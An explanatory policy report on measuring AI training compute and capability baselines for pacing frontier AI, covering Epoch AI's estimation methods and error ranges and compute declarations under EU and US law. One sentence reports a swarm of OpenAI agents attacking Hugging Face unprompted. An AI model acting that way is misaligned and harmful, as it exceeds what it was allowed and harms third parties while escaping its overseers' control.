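# Who should measure AI training compute and capabilities, and who should hold the results

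## What a baseline is and why its holder matters

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), a baseline is a recorded level of some quantity, or its rate of growth over a stated period, against which people judge later change. The two quantities that matter most are the computation used to train a model and the abilities of the finished model. Some laws already use training computation to decide which models they cover. In 2026, heads of AI companies, more than a thousand of their employees and several state legislators called for ways to control how fast the most advanced ("frontier") models improve. Nobody can tell whether a limit on that speed holds without figures for the speed before and after the limit begins. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, points out that much of the best information about progress stays inside the companies. The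 people best placed to supply the figures are therefore often the people the limit would restrict.

### Compute, capability and two kinds of baseline

Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its outputs fit the training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without a break, would take a little under twelve days to perform 10^25 FLOP. Anyone who knows the number of chips, their actual speed and the running time can estimate the training compute by multiplying them.

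Capability is harder to measure. Evaluators score a model on a set of tasks, and the score depends on which tasks they choose and on the harness, the software around the model that sets its tools, memory and number of attempts. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many such tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

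Developers can also produce figures that no outsider could. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It adds that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality and that the figure almost certainly overstates the real gain.

Models trained with the same amount of compute can differ in capability. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the most powerful models has grown about fourfold a year. Over the same period, researchers have found algorithms that reach a given level of capability with less compute, so a fixed compute ceiling allows more capable models over time. A ceiling on capability avoids that problem but leads to arguments over the tests.

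A baseline for either quantity can be a level on a date, such as the best index score on 1 January, or a rate over a reference period, such as points gained per year between 2024 and 2026. A level needs one good measurement, while a rate needs two, made with the same tests under the same conditions, and a decision about when the period starts and ends.

### How the baseline decides the outcome

Suppose a rule requires each developer to halve the yearly growth of its score on a capability index. The limit is 7.5 points a year if past growth was 15, and 5 if it was 10. A developer whose score rises by 7 points in the first year complies with the first limit but not the second, even though its models and test results are the same. In general, if *g* is past growth and *c* is the fraction of it that the rule permits, the limit is *c* × *g*, so any error in *g* causes a proportional error in the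 limit.

This can happen without any error. Suppose the score rose by 5 points in the first year, 10 in the second and 15 in the third. The average annual rise over the three years is 10 points, but the rise in the last year is 15. Both figures are correct, and the choice of reference period determines whether the developer has broken the rule.

Imprecise tests make that choice harder. If each score could be off by 2 points in either direction, growth, which is the difference between two scores, could be off by 4. With a one-year reference period, measured growth of 15 could be anything from 11 to 19, which puts the limit between 5.5 and 9.5, and the developer's 7 falls inside that range. With a three-year period, the same 4-point error applies to 30 points of growth, so the limit lies between about 4.3 and 5.7. A longer reference period therefore gives a steadier baseline, but when progress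 is speeding up, that baseline is also stricter and more dated.

Under a rule like the one in the example, a developer gains from a high estimate of its past growth and a low estimate of its present growth. If it sees the rule coming, it also has a reason to bring releases forward into the reference period. Under a fixed ceiling, it just has an incentive to understate its present figure. These incentives are the main reason it matters who does the measuring, even if everyone involved is competent.

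### Who wants a baseline

The demand for baselines comes from three uses. Legal thresholds, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, attach duties to models above a fixed level, usually of training compute. Agreed limits on pace would restrict how fast developers improve their models, or require some action once a model passes a set level. Treaties would bind states, and each state would want to check the others' figures before it held back its own developers.

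An earlier paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, discusses the second use. It examines how developers could stop together if one of them discovered a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that labs should pause in that event. Under the paper's scheme, a test result above a certain level triggers the pause. The proposals of 2026 focus more on how fast capabilities improve, because the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and models that help build their successors could make progress much faster.

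On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support work with other countries on the technical means and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated. They did not ask for a slowdown now. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories the next day, among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They turned to government because competition meant that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

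The seniority of some signatories is more informative than the number of signatures. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces a count showing that about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI arm signed. Anthropic had by far the highest share, at nearly 10%.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the signatories do not agree with each other. The comments they left beside their names, which akrolsmir (2026) preserved in *Pacing the Frontier*, show this. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic thought the risks too consequential for voluntary commitments and called for binding regulation at once. Her colleague Praneet Rathi saw a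 crucial role for the elected government in administering coordination between labs. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be excessive.

Two of the comments are directly relevant to baselines. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, wrote that any capacity to pace development must be "measurable", and warned against arbitrary thresholds that miss the true risk. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI argued that if rules apply only to public models, the most advanced capabilities may move into private systems that no independent body examines. A baseline built only from released models would also miss those systems.

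After the employees had asked the government to act, the lead legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI asked the labs to work together. Their letter of 4 September, on the New York State Assembly website (2026), described coordinated pacing as probably the only mechanism capable of preventing a catastrophe.

A week or so later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called outright for slower improvement because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, without being asked to. His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and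 on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The second step needs a baseline, since a limit on a rate means little until the parties agree on how to measure the rate. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's view that companies should set standards voluntarily in the time it takes to pass legislation.

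At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include a speed limit on AI systems improving AI systems. One option, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to develop its successors. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. Its pledge, as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". Deciding which models do so requires a baseline of the first kind, a level. Because the pledge is voluntary, Anthropic presumably makes that decision itself.

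### The case against slowing down

President Donald Trump rejected the idea. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* attributes this to fear of losing ground to China, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If a limit binds only American companies, each point of growth they give up lets a Chinese rival catch up by a point. In reply, Amodei proposes pairing pacing with restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, interpreted that combination as an attempt to hold China back and shut it out of global AI governance. Both objections make it harder to find a measurer that the two governments would accept, though neither is about measurement.

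Others suspect the companies' motives. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect established firms, because newcomers could not bear the regulatory burden. Some ways of using a baseline can make this worse. Suppose the leading developer stands at 150 on the index, a newcomer at 120, and the rule allows each of them 7.5 points a year. As long as the leader uses its full allowance, the newcomer never closes the gap. The objection is weaker against a limit on the highest score in the industry, because developers below it would be free to catch up.

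There is also some confusion about what counts as slow. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi cites a reading of the July letter in which pausing means slowing down, while pacing means only not speeding up dramatically. A developer could then keep growing at its historical rate and still be pacing itself, because the baseline is the much faster growth that automated research might bring. Amodei's September essay asks for more than this. Supporters and opponents may disagree partly because they have different baselines in mind, either the past rate or the projected one.

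Fist and Khan's group at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, takes a middle position. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, and they worry about badly made regulation. They still want companies to publish much more about how far they have automated their own research, and they consider the commercial and geopolitical risks of doing so manageable. But they would not require companies to publish those particular figures, so the companies would decide what the public can see.

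### Four tasks and four respects of independence

"Measurement" is better treated as four jobs, though much of this debate treats it as one. Somebody produces the figures by counting operations or running tests. Somebody checks whether the reported figures are true and whether anything is missing. Somebody holds the underlying data and decides who may see them. And somebody rules on whether a developer has complied and what happens if it has not.

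One body can do several of these jobs, or different bodies can share them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 federal bill that Fist and colleagues describe, developers would assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally and send confidential summaries to the Department of Commerce, which would hold them. The public would not see the assessments or the summaries.

Checking and ruling are the easiest pair to confuse. Amodei likens embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. Without that backing, an evaluator can only report that a developer has exceeded a limit. The report may still be useful, since customers, courts and legislators can act on it, but it is not enforcement. In *On Dario’s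 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports compulsory risk reports and independent audits of them, but asks who would decide what the reports must contain and whether they are good enough.

A measurer can also be independent in some ways but not others. The measured party may pay the measurer, and may be able to stop paying. It may control access, so that the measurer sees only the models and records it chooses to show. It may choose the method, including the tests, the harness and the reference period, which in the example above was enough to turn compliance into a breach. And it may have a say over publication, so an unwelcome result can go unpublished.

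Anthropic's figure for merged code is based on complete access but has none of the other three kinds of independence. The company paid for the work, chose the measure and decided to publish, though its own caveat counts in its favour. An outside auditor on contract may see nearly as much but relies on the developer for its fee. A researcher who works only from public information is free to choose the method and publish the result, but has to estimate what the developer could look up.

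## Epoch AI's public estimates of training compute

The most widely used estimates of training compute come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit founded in 2021 that has no special access to AI companies. Its public database covers more than 3,700 machine-learning models, the oldest from 1950. Where it can, Epoch AI takes the training compute from the developer's publications. When developers omit the figure, as leading ones often do, its staff estimate it from what the company has disclosed about the model or the chips or, failing that, from the model's test scores.

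### From parameters, chips or scores to FLOP

If a developer has published the size of a model and the amount of training data, the estimate is a single multiplication. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of its parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass through the model costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much. That makes 6 FLOP for every parameter and token:

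training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens count twice if the model trains on them twice. The formula fits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Some models send each token through only a few of their parts, called experts, and for these Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts only the active parameters. Epoch AI estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

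When the size or the data is secret, the chips may not be. An estimate from hardware multiplies the number of chips by the running time, by each chip's peak speed, and by utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. Chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for data from other chips, so utilisation in large training runs is typically 30 to 50%. Epoch AI works through the example of ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020 for "roughly 2500 V100-days". One V100-day is one Nvidia V100 chip running for a day, or 86,400 seconds, and the chip's peak speed is 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second with 16-bit numbers:

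2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

The institute assumed two of these inputs, the number format and the 30% utilisation. OpenAI did not state the format, and the institute chose 16 bits because a large company would probably have used them in 2020. At 50% utilisation, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22. Because of guesses like these, the institute prefers to count operations whenever it has the data.

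When Epoch knows neither a model's size nor its hardware, it estimates compute from the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve showing how scores rise with compute, using other models whose compute it knows. It then uses each curve to find the compute that would normally produce the model's score, and takes the median of these estimates across all the benchmarks.

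Epoch AI tested this method by hiding the known compute of some models and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24 and the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25. That error is less than twofold, but it puts the model above the EU AI Act's 10^25 threshold when the true figure is below it.

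The benchmark method works worst for recent models, where it would be most useful. Reasoning models, which developers have focused on since late 2024, do extra computation while they answer a question, so a high score no longer indicates how much compute was used in training. Epoch does not apply the method to them. Newer models also tend to perform better for the same amount of training compute than the models used to fit the curve, which makes the estimates too high. For that reason, Epoch gave no figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro.

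The method is also circular. If a researcher studying how strongly compute drives test scores includes models whose compute Epoch AI inferred from their scores, those models will sit close to the curve because their compute was estimated from it. They make the relationship look tighter than it is and add no evidence about it. Epoch AI asks users to exclude these estimates from such studies and marks them in the database so they can be filtered out. In an earlier comparison of Chinese and other models, Epoch AI used inferred figures for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but kept them out of its main dataset.

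A regulator that wanted separate baselines for compute and capability would have the same problem if it estimated compute from test scores, because it would be recording capability twice. It would also miss gains in efficiency, since the method assumes that a new model turns compute into scores at the same rate as older ones.

### How wide the error is

The institute gives each record one of three labels, each of which stands for a 90% confidence interval. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the last column of the table uses that rate to convert each interval into time.

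| Label | True value lies within a factor of | Typical reason | Equivalent in growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | The developer reported everything except perhaps utilisation | 8 months |
| Likely | 10 | An important input, such as the number format, is ambiguous | 17 months |
| Speculative | 31 | The developer reported neither the hardware nor the running time | About 2 years |

Epoch AI uses OpenAI's GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate, because the hardware and running time come from second-hand reports. It estimates the total at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The arithmetic is no harder than for ImageGPT, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm the reports. A factor of 31 either way would put the total between about 7 × 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI is not quite consistent in its labels, because in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP it labels the GPT-4 estimate "Low-precision"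 and uses "Speculative" for weaker ones.

A growth rate measured over many years is less affected by errors than any single estimate. If every figure in the database were double the true value, the rate would not change. If only the latest figure were wrong by a factor of 3, a fivefold annual rate measured between two points six years apart could come out as low as 4.2 or as high as 6. Epoch AI reports a 90% range of 4 to 6 for the rate.

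Some of the remaining spread comes from choices of method rather than errors. In the comparison with China, which used data up to January 2025, compute outside China grew 4.8-fold a year among the ten largest models and 4.2-fold if only the largest counted. A different statistical rule for deciding whether the growth rate had changed gave 4.3-fold. All three figures are defensible, and a developer subject to a limit on growth would prefer the highest.

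### Checking from above

Large training runs need large buildings, which give outsiders a second source of evidence, independent of what a company publishes about its models. AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it stands on roofs or beside the buildings, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its staff count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and use that figure to estimate the electrical power of the computers inside. They compare the result with company statements and with local permits, which often list the backup generators.

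Epoch AI's own analysis puts 80% of its estimates of computing power supply within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. At a Google building in Omaha, its cooling estimate of 210.5 megawatts (MW) almost exactly matched a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the staff mistook one type of cooler for another and got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was impossible for a building of that size. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources put each building between 139 and 190 MW, and the staff settled on 147 MW.

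The step from power to training compute takes a few more assumptions. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the Abilene site had 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026, about as much as two such buildings. The largest run it could support in 100 days follows in five steps:

1. Divide 300 MW by 1.4, the institute's usual ratio of a site's peak power to the power of its computers. This leaves about 214 MW.
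2. Nvidia rates each of its Grace Blackwell GPUs, the chips in question, at 1,200 watts. The surrounding servers and network raise this by a factor of 1.74 to about 2,090 watts, so the site has power for roughly 103,000 GPUs.
3. Each GPU performs at most about 5 × 10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers, so together they reach 5.1 × 10^20.
4. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. At peak speed throughout, the chips would perform 4.4 × 10^27 FLOP.
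5. At 40% utilisation, the figure falls to 1.8 × 10^27.

This assumes every chip works on the same run. The table shows how the answer changes with utilisation and with the share of chips the developer uses for training.

| Utilisation | All chips | Half the chips | A tenth of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 × 10^27 | 6.6 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 40% | 1.8 × 10^27 | 8.9 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
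| 50% | 2.2 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^26 |

The largest figure is about 17 times the smallest, and most of that range comes from the share of chips, which satellite images cannot show. The power estimate adds little uncertainty.

The number of chips is easier to check. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it told reporters that it had trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The site had enough power in April for about that many GPUs, so the claim is at least physically plausible.

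A site's power can be a very loose ceiling on the size of a training run, though. The largest data centre in the institute's November figures, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% utilisation for 100 days, it could perform about 10^28 FLOP, some 20 times as much as the largest training run in the institute's published findings. The ceiling also fails if a developer spreads one run over several sites.

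Epoch AI also misses some sites. In December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range from 30 to 79%. Small data centres escape notice, many local governments don't put permits online, and Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside. Even a well-documented site may have an unknown tenant, because AI companies' rental contracts are often secret. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) notes that SpaceX, which owns Colossus 2, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

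### What the chips are doing

AI companies use their chips mainly for final training runs, experiments, and inference (running finished models for users). OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its total capacity in terms of power, which was 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (90% range: 1.25 to 2.2 million). It also infers from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between research and inference.

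In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to the final runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data (training text that a model writes) and models that OpenAI never released. The share for final runs was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had to disclose their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

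These percentages are uncertain. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated total comes from one video model, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model, the company's share would drop to about 12%. The percentages also measure money rather than operations, and experiments probably get fewer operations per dollar. Still, all three companies spent most of their research compute on work other than final training runs. A limit on final runs would not cover that work, and an outsider could not tell whether a company had moved work from one category to the other.

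Reinforcement learning makes even the final run hard to estimate. The model attempts tasks many times, and training strengthens the behaviour that worked. Generating these attempts uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training, so an estimate that assumed 40% utilisation when actual utilisation was 10% would be four times too high. Counting operations does not help much either, because outsiders do not know how many attempts the model made.

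This mattered little when reinforcement learning was a small part of training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that most language models used to get about 100 times as much compute in their initial training on text as in all later stages combined. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to improve models by using more compute in the later stages. OpenAI then applied these methods to a smaller model, GPT-5. It outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks although it probably took less compute to train, so a baseline of training compute would have shown a decline.

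Epoch AI also leaves open whether a small model's total should include the compute that went into a larger model that wrote its training text. This would be worth settling under a compute limit, because a developer could lower a new model's recorded figure by having an older model generate more of its training data.

### No firm figure for the closed models of 2026

Reliable public estimates are hard to find for the leading closed models of 2026, whose developers keep the details secret. On 22 September, almost three weeks after Astra's release, a summary of findings by Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The summary may have been out of date, since the data centre it listed as the largest had less than half the capacity of Colossus 2. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a figure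 of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for "probably Mythos 5, possibly GPT-5.5 as well". Since these models come from different developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, the figure seems to describe the size of run that was feasible rather than what is known about either model.

Astra's training compute can be estimated only roughly, because OpenAI has not disclosed the length of the run or the utilisation. If 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs ran for 60 to 150 days at 30 to 50% utilisation, the total would be between about 8 × 10^26 and 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP, which would put Astra above Grok 4. The total would be smaller if all the chips worked together only in the last phase.

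Press reports can add errors. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) has the right number in its headline, but its text changes the GPUs to "server racks". One such rack holds 72 GPUs, so the text, taken literally, implies more than seven million chips. The article also quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had spoken of GPUs.

### Who pays for the estimates and who uses them

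Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given about $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026 and $2.74 million for the data centre tracker. That is roughly 95% of the money from listed donations with a stated amount. Epoch AI therefore relies very heavily on one donor for its income and very little on the companies it measures.

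Epoch AI does some paid work for companies whose training compute it estimates. Its clients include Google DeepMind, xAI and OpenAI, for which it developed a mathematics benchmark, as well as the EU's AI Office, the British government and investment firms. It also puts part of its savings into AI and semiconductor stocks, so it gains when the industry grows. It says it looks for projects with public results and full editorial control, though it makes exceptions for some confidential advice to governments. These ties seem less worrying for compute estimates than for private test results, because anyone can see the utilisation or running time assumed in an estimate and object to it.

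Epoch AI says that the British government and the Stanford AI Index, a yearly statistical report, cite its research. Governments often care more about how many models a threshold would catch than about any one model's exact compute. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out another 22, so the count could have been from 33 to 55 even if all 33 were placed correctly. It projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Ranges like these are probably good enough for setting a threshold, since a legislature can revise it.

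### Whether a public record is worth its error

The argument for using Epoch AI as a source of baselines is that its work is open. Its data are free to reuse, many entries include notes on how staff reached the figure, and anyone can send corrections to a public address. A reader who thinks 30% utilisation is too low can recalculate the estimate with 50%. Commercial alternatives are less open. The research firm SemiAnalysis also tracks data centres by satellite but sells its model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. However, the Federation notes that Epoch AI's method lacks a detailed explanation of how to analyse the images.

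A developer cannot stop Epoch AI from publishing, and it cannot easily hide a data center that draws a gigawatt, so outside estimates are useful for catching a large lie about compute. If a company declared 10^26 FLOP for a run that used 10^27, a "Confident" estimate would expose the lie. It would miss an understatement by half, and a "Speculative" estimate might miss even the tenfold one.

The error is a more serious obstacle to enforcing a limit on how fast training compute grows. Suppose a rule allowed compute to double each year and a developer kept to the historical rate of fivefold growth a year. After one year, its compute would be 2.5 times the permitted level. Growth is the ratio of two estimates. If each estimate is accurate to within a factor of 3 and their errors are independent, the ratio is accurate to within a factor of about 4.7, too imprecise to reveal the breach. The breach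 would become detectable after two years, when compute reached 6.25 times the permitted level, but by then the developer would have trained the models that the rule was meant to delay. With two "Speculative" estimates, detection would take between five and six years.

Better methods could narrow these bands somewhat, but they are wide mostly because developers withhold information. Five facts are enough for a "Confident" estimate from hardware: the type of chip, the number of chips, the running time, the number format and the utilisation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has named the type of chip used for Astra, and OpenAI has given only a rough number of chips.

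## Compute declarations under the EU AI Act and US law

In a compute declaration, a developer calculates its own model's training compute and submits the figure to a public authority, which holds it. The EU has required such declarations since August 2025. In the United States, a federal order introduced a similar duty in 2023, but the next president revoked it. California and New York have since passed laws with a compute threshold, but neither state requires developers to report their training compute.

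### The duty to notify in the EU

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It classifies some of them as having "systemic risk", a category meant for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers of these models have extra duties to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and attack.

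The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate training compute before a large run begins, because developers have to reserve chips long in advance. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, the provider must keep monitoring the total and notify the Commission once it knows the model will exceed that threshold. In the notification, the provider gives the compute to two significant figures and describes how it made the estimate. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

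A provider can use evidence such as benchmark results to argue that its model does not belong in the class despite its compute. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so a lower figure helps the provider even above the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

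Providers of smaller general-purpose models must record their training compute in technical documentation and hand it over on request, unless the model is open-source. The Commission must keep business secrets confidential, but the Act requires it to publish a list of the models with systemic risk. The public can therefore learn that a model is classified as having systemic risk without learning its training compute.

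### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to request technical documentation, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Fines, including those for failing to notify, can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases the Commission can have a model withdrawn from the market.

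The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies but did not name them, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later said that about ten developers of the most advanced models had received questions on safety and that about 20 companies had received questions on copyright and training data (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). She named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients.

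According to Mondaq, the safety requests covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Mondaq's list does not include training compute, but it may have come up indirectly, because Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes that the AI Office now expects them to have checked their models against the criteria for systemic risk.

The AI Office can check a declared figure but has not announced a routine for doing so. It could request the records behind the figure and fine a provider for a misleading answer. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who could report a training run that their employer left out. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building its own secure test environments to avoid relying only on what providers tell it. These will be of little use for checking compute, because tests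 on a finished model measure what it can do and give only a rough indication of how many operations went into it.

### The 10^26 threshold in the United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold ten times higher than the EU's. It required companies to tell the Department of Commerce about any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 operations, and to report the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to declare their clusters. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

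By then California's legislature had put the same number into a bill, SB 1047. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 threshold but drops the cost test.

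SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers above the threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the law's main targets according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law does not require any of these developers to report how much compute they used.

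New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same compute threshold for models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that lawmakers originally used compute to define a large developer too, but replaced that test with one based on revenue. Large developers must file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* lists the contents as the company's identity, its contact details and, if it is privately held, its owners, so compute is again not included.

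The law allows the New York department to consider additional reporting requirements, and large developers will pay for the office that administers the filings, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Lawmakers removed the original bill's requirement that large developers hire outside auditors.

In both states, developers decide for themselves whether they have passed 10^26, which also makes the threshold harder to revise. From 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to change the definitions, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) notes. Because SB 53 gives the department no declared figures, it will probably have to rely on public estimates to work out how many models a new threshold would cover.

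### Which operations count

Developers could follow all these laws in good faith and still calculate different compute totals, because it is not obvious which computation counts as training. The Commission's guidelines settle many of the doubtful cases, as does the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a set of principles from an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

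Both methods count each operation once, whatever the number format. Chips perform more operations per second when the numbers are shorter, so a developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers may have to declare up to twice as much compute for the same chips and running time. Both methods also exclude recomputation, in which chips repeat a calculation to avoid storing its result, because the repetition saves memory without improving the model.

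Declared totals would also leave out most failed runs. The Forum excludes discarded versions and branches of a model, and the Commission excludes experiments that improve the model only through what people learn from them. Since final runs use only a small share of research compute, declared totals would miss most of that compute.

The European Commission and the Forum differ most on synthetic data. If one model generates text to train another, the Commission counts the operations used to generate it, including text the developer discards. It excludes publicly accessible text. The Forum has no rule on synthetic data.

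A developer can pass on an older model's abilities through distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the older one. The Commission does not count the compute that trained the older model in that case, but it counts all the compute behind the older model's parameters if the new model starts from them. The Forum has no rule on distillation, but it counts all the compute involved when a developer joins several models and trains them further as one.

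Neither document has a specific rule for the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. They resemble synthetic data because the model writes them and then learns from some of them, so the Commission's rule probably covers them. The Commission excludes the training of reward models, which grade the attempts. California's definition includes reinforcement learning but does not specify whether the attempts count.

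The Commission lets providers estimate training compute by any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. The Frontier Model Forum accepts shortcuts in the calculation if together they change the total by less than 5%, though this limit applies only to the approximations, not to the error of the whole estimate.

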